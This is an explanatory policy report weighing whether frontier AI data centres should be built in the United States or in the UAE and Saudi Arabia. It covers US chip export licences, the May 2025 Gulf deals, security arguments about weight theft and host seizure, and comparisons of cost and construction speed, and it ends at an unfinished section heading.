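# Should frontier AI compute be built in the United States or in the Gulf?

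## What has the United States allowed the Gulf to build?

Frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time, depends on very large data centres. The American companies that lead the field have so far put most of theirs in the United States. Since 2025, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have offered land, energy and capital for sites on the same scale, with the backing of the Trump administration, the chip designer Nvidia and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The Institute for Progress (a Washington think tank), Leopold Aschenbrenner (an investor and former OpenAI researcher) and the AI company Anthropic have argued for building in the United States, mainly on security grounds. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), published by AGSI, a Washington institute on Gulf affairs, reports that in September 2026 Silicon Valley was exploring moving some of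 its demand for computing abroad and that both Gulf states were trying to attract it.

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of specialised chips and the equipment that powers, cools and connects them. Compute is the processing power of those chips, and a cluster is a large group of chips linked to work on one task. Builders measure a site's size by the electricity it can draw. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

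Training creates a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, over weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model for users. Chips constantly exchange data during training, so they need very fast links to one another, but no customer is waiting for an answer, and engineers can send the finished weights anywhere over a network. A training site can therefore go wherever there is power and land. Distance matters somewhat more for inference. Developers often build near users to reduce delays and the cost of moving data, according to *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Express Tribune. But someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer will hardly notice an extra tenth of a second.

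The US government has a say over foreign sites because American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's advanced AI chips. US export law covers chips of American design even when a factory in Taiwan makes them, and it covers later resale from one foreign country to another. When the law requires an export licence, the seller must get one from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before shipping. BIS can attach conditions to the licence, such as physical security at the site, checks on customers, or limits on remote access (using the chips from another country over the internet).

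The United States also starts well ahead in AI computing power. It hosted about three-quarters of the computing power in the worldwide dataset of AI clusters used in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), while China hosted about 15%. The dataset covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world total, so the worldwide shares are estimates.

### Licences and caps, 2023 to January 2025

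Gulf buyers have needed a licence for advanced AI chips since late 2023. That October, the Biden administration extended its China chip controls to more than 40 other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, because it feared that chips sold there would end up with Chinese buyers.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI company, in return for a minority stake and a board seat for Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. G42's earlier ties to China had worried American officials, so the two companies signed a binding agreement assuring the American and Emirati governments that the technology would be secure and used responsibly. The New York Times reported that G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. The licence requirement stayed in place. In later deals, the Gulf side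 also got access to American technology in return for promises about security.

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to replace case-by-case bargaining with a general system. Commerce published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy practically none. All other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Israel and Poland, were in the middle tier and faced a national cap on chips.

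Commerce capped chip imports by "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. As a middle-tier country, the UAE could import 790 million units in total from 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of the time, counts for about 15,800 units, so the cap came to about 50,000 H100s. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so the whole allowance would have filled a site of about 70 MW. A security agreement with Washington could have doubled the allowance.

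Larger volumes had to go through companies that Commerce had vetted. An Emirati company such as G42 could apply for a status that allowed it up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027, provided it met American security standards. An American cloud company could apply for a broader status if it kept at least half of its AI compute in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed up to 70,000 of them in the UAE. These terms allowed sizeable Gulf sites, but most of each American company's compute would have stayed in the United States.

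### The deals of May 2025

The Diffusion Rule's caps never applied. On 13 May 2025, as President Trump began a tour of the Gulf, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. But in July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer planned one, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Even without the rule, every chip sale to the UAE and Saudi Arabia was still covered by an older licence requirement, which Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites in explaining why the chips were so slow to arrive.

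On 15 May Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), describes a ten-square-mile site, powered by nuclear, solar and gas, that G42 would build and operate with several American companies. The compute was for American "hyperscalers", the operators of the largest cloud services, and for other cloud providers that the governments approved. The two governments also promised to tighten the checks on who rents it. The stated purpose was to serve the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 km of the UAE. That purpose describes inference, but nothing about such a site would prevent a tenant from training a frontier model there, and Gulf officials hoped for chips that would let their own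 companies do so.

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and its partners. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported in October that the companies expected the first 200 MW to operate by the end of the year.

The figures for these plans do not all have the same standing. The two governments signed a framework on technology cooperation in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). In it, the UAE committed to matching investments in American AI infrastructure. The White House explained at the time that the UAE would invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. The UAE also promised to prevent chip diversion, the physical transfer of chips from an approved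 buyer or site to one that is barred from having them. The campus and Stargate UAE were both project announcements.

The best-known figure, 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, comes from Reuters. Its sources described a preliminary agreement under which a fifth of the chips would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building in the UAE. The governments did not announce it.

Saudi Arabia's deals that same week were mostly commercial. Humain, a state-owned AI company launched the day before Trump arrived, said it would buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000. The American and Saudi governments did not sign a memorandum on AI until November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington.

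### The first licences

None of these documents was an export licence, and for six months neither G42 nor Humain had one for the new chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised each company to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the generation after the H100. According to Just Security, that was enough for a data centre of about 100 MW in each country. The department attached security and reporting requirements, and reportedly approved the purchases only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges.

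At that density, a 1 GW site needs about 350,000 Blackwell chips, and the full Abu Dhabi campus about 1.75 million. G42's licence covered about 2% of the chips needed for the planned campus, and about a third of the 100,000 a year it had sought. Humain had publicised a target of 600,000 chips over three years. Still, the licences were generous by the standard of the Diffusion Rule, which Trump had scrapped. Under that rule, a Blackwell chip counted as more than two H100s, so either licence alone would have exceeded a middle-tier country's basic three-year cap.

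Chip deliveries lagged behind US approvals. Humain received at least some of its Blackwell chips in December 2025. G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size by the time the Commerce Department changed the rules again in July 2026.

### The UAE rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS upgraded the UAE's standing in US export law, citing the country's defence partnership with the United States and its support in the war with Iran. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, removes the UAE from two groups that BIS uses to restrict trade relevant to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons, and adds it to group A:5, alongside traditional American allies.

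That move alone would have lifted the chip licence requirement for all buyers in the UAE except those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, because BIS does not enforce it against other buyers in A:5 countries. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE by name and listed the exempt recipients.

| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced AI chips? | Terms |
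|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Does not extend to state-owned corporations, contractors or grantees |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud subsidiary | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed fund for AI investments | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
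| Any other company | Yes | May ask BIS for a place on the list |

The exemption holds only if the final recipient and every end user of the chips are on the list. A UAE bank that orders the same servers still needs a licence, and so does G42 if it takes delivery for an unlisted end user. Anthropic is not on the list. Companies apply to BIS to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

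The rule is not a general easing for chips, as Morgan Lewis notes, and Just Security goes further than the text when it describes the rule as lifting restrictions on exports of advanced chips to the UAE. But the difference is small for the Abu Dhabi campus, because the list includes G42, which is building it, and most of the American companies likely to rent space there. The rule also sets no limit on how many chips a listed company may receive. And because Commerce had imposed its security conditions through licences, new shipments to G42 no longer carry them, as Just Security points out.

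G42 and Core42 have the weakest position among the exempt. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that the two must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or reapply to keep their status. BIS did not define the phrase, which could refer to place of incorporation, headquarters or ownership. The binding text does not mention nationality. Under it, the authorisation lapses on that date unless BIS gives notice, so even if G42 had become American by some measure, it would still need BIS to act. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of the company. In July Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors.

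The rest of export law still applies to sales to anyone on the list. Sellers must obey the end-use and end-user rules in Part 744 of the export regulations, which restrict supplies to weapons programmes and companies on the government's blacklist, among others. A seller who supplies chips knowing that they are likely to be diverted breaks the law, whoever the buyer is.

Saudi Arabia got none of this. BIS still enforces the licence requirement there for every buyer, so Humain must keep applying for permission, as must any American company that wants to fill a Saudi data centre with advanced chips. Humain has not scaled back its plans as a result. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), in the Saudi business daily Al Eqtisadiah, put them at more than 6 GW in September 2026. The licence that Commerce announced in November 2025 would cover less than 2% of that. Morgan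 Lewis expects the UAE rule to serve as the template if Washington upgrades other Gulf states.

### Trump's threat of a tax

In early December 2026, the July list still governs who may receive chips in the UAE, and Saudi buyers still need licences. The president has since cast doubt on whether he wants American companies to build abroad. At a White House news conference on 20 November, Trump said, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries." He then said they could, but that he would put "a tremendous tax" on them if they did. His reason was that otherwise "China will take all of them" (Mollman, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, 2026). Trump added that he had not yet told his own officials. He did not explain how the tax would work, which companies would pay it or when it would start, and an Associated Press report,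 *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (ABC News, 2026), also found no details.

The threat literally covers the Gulf, since Trump spoke of "other countries" without exception. But his only example was a project in Finland, and the reports of the news conference do not show him mentioning the UAE or Saudi Arabia. A tax on Gulf sites would penalise American companies for using a campus that Trump helped to unveil, with chips that his Commerce Department had exempted from licensing four months earlier. It is also unclear whether a company that rents space in a data centre built by G42 would count as building one.

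The White House repeated the remarks in its summary of the briefing, but *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026) found no policy in any White House release that day. No order, rule or bill to carry out the threat had appeared by early December. A new tax would ordinarily need an act of Congress, where Democrats take control in January 2027.

In *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026), the Middle East business journal MEED counted the warning as a policy risk to $153 billion of planned projects. But Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, published in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, suggested that the warning could give the Gulf's own technology companies an edge. Those companies would still need American chips, and G42's exemption expires in April.

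## Why do some argue that frontier compute should stay in the United States?

*Compute in America* (2024), a three-part series from the Institute for Progress, makes the most detailed case for building at home, though it predates the Gulf deals. Its stated goals were to build AI computing infrastructure in the United States, develop new energy sources to run it and protect the resulting models from theft.

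### The case for 5 GW clusters at home

Brian Potter, who writes about construction, began the series with *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024). A large data centre holds tens of thousands of computers in racks. Almost all the electricity they use turns into heat, and removing 100 megawatts of heat by air requires moving about 12 million cubic feet (340,000 cubic metres) of air a minute. A rack of Nvidia's H100s draws more than 40 kilowatts, and a next-generation rack draws 120. Ordinary air cooling can cool racks that draw 20 to 30 kilowatts, so AI sites are moving to liquid cooling. Builders can solve these problems in any country, but electricity is harder to find. A data centre takes one or two years to build, while an energy consultant quoted by Potter put the wait for power at "three years to none".

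In October 2024 Tim Fist and Arnab Datta of the Institute for Progress published the second part, *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States*. The compute used to train the largest models had been growing about fivefold a year. Developers can absorb some of that growth by training for longer or keeping their chips busier, but Fist and Datta calculated that this would cover at most an 11-fold increase, or about 18 months of growth, after which developers would need bigger clusters. They expected the largest cluster to need about a million chips and 5 GW by 2030, up from about 100,000 chips in the largest then under construction. They doubted that American power supply would grow fast enough and expected companies to look abroad.

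Proponents give three reasons for building the clusters in the United States. First, whoever can build and use the biggest data centres will capture much of the economic value of AI. Second, the US government will have more oversight of how companies develop the most powerful models and who gets to use them. Third, thieves are more likely to fail, because American intelligence agencies have more resources than their foreign counterparts and can respond to attacks on American soil.

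The economic argument for keeping compute in the United States is the weakest, because an American company that rents a cluster in Abu Dhabi still owns the model and collects the revenue. The host gains construction work, some permanent jobs and rent. Oversight depends more on where the cluster is. American officials can inspect a site in Texas, and American courts can compel its operator to produce records. In Abu Dhabi, the US government needs the host's cooperation or conditions it attached to the chip exports in advance.

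Fist and Datta were mainly concerned with training. They accepted that companies would build much of their inference capacity near customers, and suggested that if electricity was scarce, policymakers might reserve new American supply for training.

### Special Compute Zones

The final part, *A Policy Playbook for 5 GW Clusters in 5 Years*, which Fist and Datta wrote for the Institute for Progress in early 2025, proposes that the government offer AI companies faster access to power, which they badly want, in exchange for stronger security. These companies are racing one another, so one that spends enough to keep out China's best state hackers risks falling behind. Yet much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on the public.

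The federal government would designate "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least 5 GW, on federal land, beside nuclear plants, at retiring coal plants or over good geothermal resources. It would speed up permits and help finance the power plants. The companies would have to invest in security against the most sophisticated attackers. Fist and Datta listed existing security standards to start from, including the strictest level of the Pentagon's certification for contractors. They also wanted federal agencies to screen staff, protect chip shipments and test the data centres' defences with simulated attacks.

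They argued that the president could do most of this without Congress, using two laws:

- The Defense Production Act lets the president direct suppliers to fill certain orders first, and Fist and Datta would have used that power for gas turbines and transformers. Another part of the act allows federal lending, and the loan contracts could carry the security requirements. Fist and Datta thought that this lending power might even override environmental review, though they acknowledged that this would break with practice.
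- The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Agencies can exempt whole classes of action that have little effect, known as categorical exclusions. Fist and Datta wanted such exclusions for the early stages of federal loans, so that a developer could draw money for design work and equipment orders before the full review ended.

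In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres. Fist and Datta argued that the order lacked a full plan for speeding up permits or dealing with the turbine shortage, required clean power when gas was the realistic option for the next few years, and set security requirements too weak to stop a capable foreign state.

President Trump's July 2025 order on data centre permits filled much of the gap on energy and permits. It offered federal land and financial support, told agencies to find more categorical exclusions, and backed gas, coal and nuclear power. But it revoked Biden's order, including the security requirements, and set no security standard for the companies it helped. The administration's AI Action Plan, released the same day, called for high-security data centres, but for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Commercial developers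 got quicker permits without the obligations that Fist and Datta had meant them to accept in return.

### Aschenbrenner's argument about control

Aschenbrenner made a blunter case in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work of human experts, within a few years, and he expected it to decide military power. In the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he argued that companies might train and run AGI on the clusters they were then planning, and that putting those clusters under a Gulf monarchy would create an "irreversible security risk". He warned that someone could steal the weights and perhaps send them to China. The host could also seize the data centre when the race to build AGI became intense, or get its way by threatening to. He compared making chips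 abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and putting an AGI data centre abroad to building and storing nuclear weapons there.

Aschenbrenner would also accept sites in "close democratic allies", but few allies have enough electricity to host many. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 GW of demand would take up about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of Britain's.

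He thought American natural gas could supply the power. By his estimate, a 10 GW cluster would use only a few percent of US gas production. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields, around Pennsylvania, already produced enough gas to generate almost 150 GW. Powering a 100 GW cluster with new gas would take about 1,200 wells, which 40 rigs could drill in less than a year, and about $100 billion worth of power plants. He conceded that building enough turbines would be harder than finding the gas, and blamed climate commitments and slow permits for most of the remaining delay.

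Developers have since turned to gas on a large scale. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's May 2026 check of the essay's forecasts, lists ten gas plants that Meta ordered for its planned Hyperion campus in Louisiana, a 5 GW partnership between Microsoft, Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1 in West Texas, and more than 250 GW of new gas capacity in the US pipeline. Much of this is still only ordered or planned, but it shows that companies were willing to set aside the climate objection, which Aschenbrenner had counted among the main obstacles.

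### What a host could do with a seized cluster

A government that took over a data centre would get working chips. Nvidia says its chips have no remote off switch, so the government could train its own models on them, run models that anyone can download, or rent the chips to someone else. In Abu Dhabi, state-backed G42 is building the campus, but OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE, so the government would have to take control from American companies.

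The host would find it harder to run the tenant's own frontier model, because it would need the weights in readable form. The tenant can encrypt the stored copies, keep the keys in the United States and erase everything if it has warning. But the chips must decrypt the weights to use them, and Aschenbrenner notes that stealing weights through the signals that hardware gives off is far easier with physical access. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix demonstrated a related attack, using less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD processors. Most AI chips keep weights in memory inside the chip package, which is harder to tap, but a state could spend far more than the researchers did.

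A Gulf host that seized a cluster could not keep it at the frontier. The US government would block new chips and spare parts, and the American engineers would probably leave. Fist and Datta estimate that AI chips have a useful life of about four years. If training needs kept growing fivefold a year, a cluster that could train a frontier model when it was seized would have only about 4% of the compute needed to train one two years later. Aschenbrenner compares the danger to America's dependence on Gulf oil in the 1970s, but a nationalised oilfield can produce for decades. The host would also risk its defence partnership with the United States and its investments in American companies.

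In normal times, then, a host country would seem to lose more than it gained by seizing the compute. Aschenbrenner was writing about a different situation, in which AI systems have begun to automate AI research and a lead of a few months may decide the outcome. A host that believed it was in that situation would care little about losing chip deliveries two years later. The argument therefore depends on how fast and how decisive one thinks AI progress will be, and on how much compute the host could seize. The first 200 MW due at Stargate UAE would be worth much less to it than the 5 GW campus.

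Theft of weights is a danger even without such a race. A thief can copy them in secret, the copy does not wear out, and Fist and Datta point out that running a stolen model costs little compared with training it. Keeping training at home and sending only inference abroad does not help much, since a data centre must hold the weights to run the model. Aschenbrenner insists in *Lock Down the Labs*, his chapter on security, that inference clusters need the same protection as training clusters. Fist and Datta were more willing to see inference go overseas.

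### Anthropic's sites and its Gulf investors

Among leading developers, Anthropic has argued most openly for American sites. *Build AI in America* (July 2025) projected that a single training run would use a 2 GW data centre in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028, and that the whole US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028. It proposed leasing Defense and Energy Department land to avoid local zoning, carrying out one shared environmental review for many data centres, and connecting sites to the grid faster, all under existing law. Anthropic had a commercial interest in these measures because it needs the power. Unlike the Institute for Progress plan, the report's summary of proposals does not ask companies to accept security requirements in return.

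Anthropic also supported limits on chip exports. In April 2025 it backed the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule and asked for tighter terms, including a lower cap on the chips that buyers in middle-tier countries could obtain without a licence.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later decided to seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, according to a message to staff that WIRED obtained in July 2025. He put the capital available in the Middle East at $100 billion or more and wrote that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it, according to WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*. He acknowledged that the deals would enrich dictators. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian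 regimes to secure AI funding*.

Amodei wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" but still opposed large training clusters in the Middle East because they could give authoritarian governments military power or leverage over democracies. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that such governments could in principle seize data centres on their soil and use the AI running there, though he worried about this less than about China.

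The Qatar Investment Authority joined an Anthropic funding round in September 2025, and MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI fund, helped lead a $30 billion round in February 2026. Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* that MGX was one of the big winners when Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Varghese (2026) put the fund's gain at $20 billion in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* and noted that MGX also backs rival developers. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) contrasted Abu Dhabi's part-ownership of Anthropic with the company's stated aim of keeping AI away from repressive regimes.

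That criticism is a fair point about consistency, but it does little to weaken the security argument. A minority shareholder cannot copy model weights or take over a data center. It can hint that it will stay out of the next funding round, but a public listing weakens that threat because the company can raise money elsewhere.

Anthropic has kept to its position on where to build and has announced no sites in the Gulf. Its large cluster with Amazon is in New Carlisle, Indiana, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that it has more computing power than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined. In August 2026, Kobie (2026) described in *Reports* a six-year, $45 billion deal for 460 MW at the Monarch Compute Campus in West Virginia. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) covers further American sites that Anthropic will rent from their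 owners, the Australian group Macquarie and Singapore's state fund GIC. Foreign investors can therefore pay for data centres that stay in the United States.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own clouds, and all three are on the UAE's licence-free list. Any of them could run those models in a Gulf data centre without Anthropic building anything there, if its contract with Anthropic allowed it.

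### How much security an American site adds

Fist and Datta themselves say that American developers and data centre operators are "ill-equipped" to protect their models from sophisticated attackers. They measure the problem with a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation. The scale runs from Security Level 1, which stops an amateur with $1,000, to Level 5, which might stop a leading state that spends up to $1 billion on one operation. Fist and Datta propose Level 4, which is enough to defeat such a state's routine operations, as an ambitious target for the next clusters.

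The known thefts and attempts that proponents cite all targeted companies in the United States. In 2023 a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from its internal messaging system. In 2024 a Chinese group sent OpenAI staff phishing emails to get at sensitive data, and prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking AI secrets for two Chinese firms. None of these cases required entering a data centre, so moving a data centre from Abu Dhabi to Texas would have made no difference.

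Research secrets are especially hard to confine to one site. Another RAND report finds that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That knowledge is in code, documents, messages and people's heads, most of them in California wherever the cluster is. Equipment is also a weak point in either country. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, warns that foreign-made components in American data centres could be used for hidden surveillance or sabotage, and that replacing the suppliers would take years.

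Defences have improved since 2024, though not to the level that Fist and Datta wanted. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its protection of model weights, partly by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, a measure that would work in any country. The new standard covers criminals and other non-state attackers, but not the most capable states. AI Frontiers' commentary *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (April 2025) argued that stopping those states would take unprecedented security. The industry has not yet agreed on a design for it. More than 50 participants, including AI companies and data centre operators, are working on a standard through the project described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

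Building in the United States removes one potential attacker, the Gulf host government, which would have influence over a local site's guards, technicians and power supply. It also makes physical tampering harder for everyone else, and lets American agencies vet staff and investigate break-ins directly. These advantages grow with the value of the weights. Location adds much less protection against a hacker in China or a bribed employee in San Francisco, and the operator's own defences matter more in those cases. Washington has also used its powers inconsistently. The licences of November 2025 imposed security conditions on chips bound for Abu Dhabi, while a company installing the same chips in Texas needed no licence and faced no such conditions.

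## Is the Gulf a cheaper or faster place to build?

### What the Gulf governments offer

The UAE and Saudi Arabia depend heavily on oil and gas and want income that will outlast them. In the Washington Examiner's *America holds the chips*, an Emirati commentator describes a grandfather who dived for pearls and a father who worked in oil, and says the next resource is compute, which the UAE wants to produce and rent out to its whole region. The commentator calls this the country's most ambitious bet and the one most likely to fail. In October 2026, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, described AI services as a possible Emirati export, EconoTimes reported.

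The Gulf states offer American developers cheap fossil fuels and sovereign wealth funds that can pay construction costs up front. The UAE also invested early in nuclear power. Karen Young of Columbia University says in MEED's *Gulf seizes AI opportunities* that nuclear plants are expensive but easier to permit and build there because money and decision-making are concentrated.

The UAE's officials can also tell state-owned utilities to serve data centres first. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), points out that an American developer has to deal with several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments. The paper adds that a company in the Gulf can serve customers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East.

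Money is less tied to the Gulf than the other attractions are. A developer can take Gulf capital without putting its chips in the region, as Anthropic's case shows. MGX is also backing a French data centre venture worth more than $30 billion.

### What is running so far

Stargate UAE, the 1 GW first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, had no computing capacity in operation on 23 November 2026, according to *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a page in the research organisation Epoch AI's database of large AI sites. Epoch AI projected that the first two buildings, totalling 200 MW, would start up in December, but its latest satellite image of the site dates from November 2025, before the war with Iran. The image showed two partly finished buildings and no clear sign of work on others. A similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, is running more than a year late.

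The full gigawatt would need about eight more buildings of 100 MW each. Epoch AI's median estimate for finishing them is January 2028, at a total cost of about $38 billion including chips. The remaining 4 GW of the campus has no comparable timetable. Humain's 6 GW of planned sites in Saudi Arabia still depend on further chip licences.

OpenAI's American sites are further along, though progress varies between them. In spring 2026 its data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running Nvidia's Blackwell chips using both on-site gas and grid power, while a planned 2 GW site in the next county had no capacity and was not due for completion until late 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

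### What cheap energy is worth

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI compute. In their policy playbook for the Institute for Progress, Fist and Datta put the capital cost of a data centre at about $45,000 per H100 chip at 2024 prices, or $11,250 a year over four years. They put electricity at about 5% of that yearly figure, or roughly $560. Free electricity would therefore have cut the total yearly cost by less than 5%, and half-price electricity by a little over 2%.

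The electricity estimate of $560 a year per H100 is on the low side. An H100 drawing 1.4 kilowatts around the clock uses about 12,300 kilowatt-hours a year, so the estimate implies a price of 4.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 8 cents, which is closer to the average American industrial price, the bill would be about $980, or 9% of the capital cost.

Electricity counts for more in a more recent estimate. The investment firm New Street Research, cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, estimates that yearly depreciation on chips and servers is about seven times the cost of electricity. At that ratio, halving the price of power would save about 6% of the two costs combined. That saving could be a reason to choose one of two otherwise equal sites, but a few months of lost revenue would outweigh it.

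The Gulf's power is also unlikely to be cheaper. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, compares the cost of building and running a 100 MW site in the United States and the UAE. The estimated totals are about the same. The United States has cheaper energy, a milder environment and an established data centre industry, while the UAE has lower building costs and fewer permit delays. GovAI calls the estimates provisional because nobody had yet built a data centre of 100 MW or more in the UAE. It suggests that American companies may be interested in the UAE for the subsidies, for the business that Emirati investment brings, or to hedge against delays at home.

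The case for cheap power is stronger in Saudi Arabia. In *AI and Energy*, a study from the Saudi research centre KAPSARC, Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues find that low tariffs keep the kingdom competitive despite its high cooling needs. But they too find that electricity prices have only a moderate effect on project costs, and that how fully the operator uses the chips and how efficient the hardware is matter more.

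*Moving bits instead of watts* (2026), a study of construction costs by region, estimates that water shortages add as much as $1.50 per watt in West Asia, because power plants need water as well as the data centres. Land adds as much as $1.63 per watt in the United States, so the two roughly cancel out. Each is at most about 4% of the cost of a site with its chips, which Epoch AI estimates at about $38 per watt for Stargate UAE.

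### What speed is worth

GovAI's comparison leaves out differences in how long large sites wait for a grid connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues focus their comparison on time. They modelled the same 100 MW data centre in ten countries and calculated its life-cycle value, which is the total of its future cash flows discounted to the present.

In the model, a large technology company pays for the site from its own cash, fills it with Blackwell chips and replaces them every four years. It runs the site for twelve years, after which the model adds a resale value of eight times average annual earnings. The chips are busy 70% of the time and initially rent for $10 an hour. The discount rate is about 6% after inflation, and revenue is the same in every country. An American site is worth about $10 billion on these assumptions, and the model estimates how much various setbacks would reduce that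 value.

| Change to a 100 MW site in the United States | Loss of life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | about $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | about $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, of which buyers bear 60% | $172 million |
| On-site gas turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |

Delay is expensive because the site could earn nearly $200 million a month when new. Most of that revenue is postponed rather than lost, but later money is worth less, and some of the capital sits idle in the meantime. Delay also hurts AI developers in a way this estimate does not include, because a company that gets its chips later trains its next AI model later.

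The UAE was the cheapest of the ten countries and the United States the second cheapest, with a gap of about 3.5%, or $350 million. These figures are from before the war. Time to power, measured from a project's approval until its chips are running, averaged 22 months in the UAE and 24 in the United States.

Two months explain only part of the gap. If a year costs $550 million, two months cost about $90 million. Scaling down the three-month figure instead gives about $120 million. Either way, speed accounts for between a quarter and a third of the UAE's advantage. (The model discounts by whole years, so its results for short delays are uneven.)

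The paper's appendices describe the method but do not break down the remaining $230 million or more. Tax probably explains much of it. The UAE taxes large multinationals' profits at 15%, compared with a federal rate of 21% in the United States, although American companies also owe some US tax on what they earn abroad. Construction costs differ too, but around 80% of the capital goes to chips and other computing equipment, which cost about the same everywhere. The UAE's heat raises its costs, since cooling in a hot climate costs about $60 million more than in Finland.

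Even the UAE's two-month lead is uncertain, because it depends on an upward adjustment to the American figures. Phillips-Robins and colleagues started from 20 US projects in Epoch AI's database. Those that relied mainly on their own power took 13 months on average, and those that relied on the grid took 25. These figures would make the American average 19 months, three months less than the UAE's. The researchers had sound reasons to raise them to 18 and 30 months, since queues have lengthened since those projects began and the database may over-represent unusually fast projects.

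There is less evidence for the UAE. According to a note in the Carnegie Endowment paper, the 22-month figure rests largely on Epoch AI's projection for Stargate UAE, which had not yet opened. If its first buildings start up in December, they will have taken about 18 months from when the land was cleared. Abilene's first phase took about 16 months by Epoch AI's estimate, and Amazon had nearly 500 MW running for Anthropic in Indiana within 18 months. The best American sites are therefore at least as fast as the UAE's flagship.

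Customer demand matters more than any of these factors. In the model, a 5% rise in steady revenue adds about 8.5% to a site's value, more than twice the UAE's pre-war advantage. A company that expected even slightly stronger demand at one location would have good reason to ignore the cost comparison.

### Whether the United States has enough power

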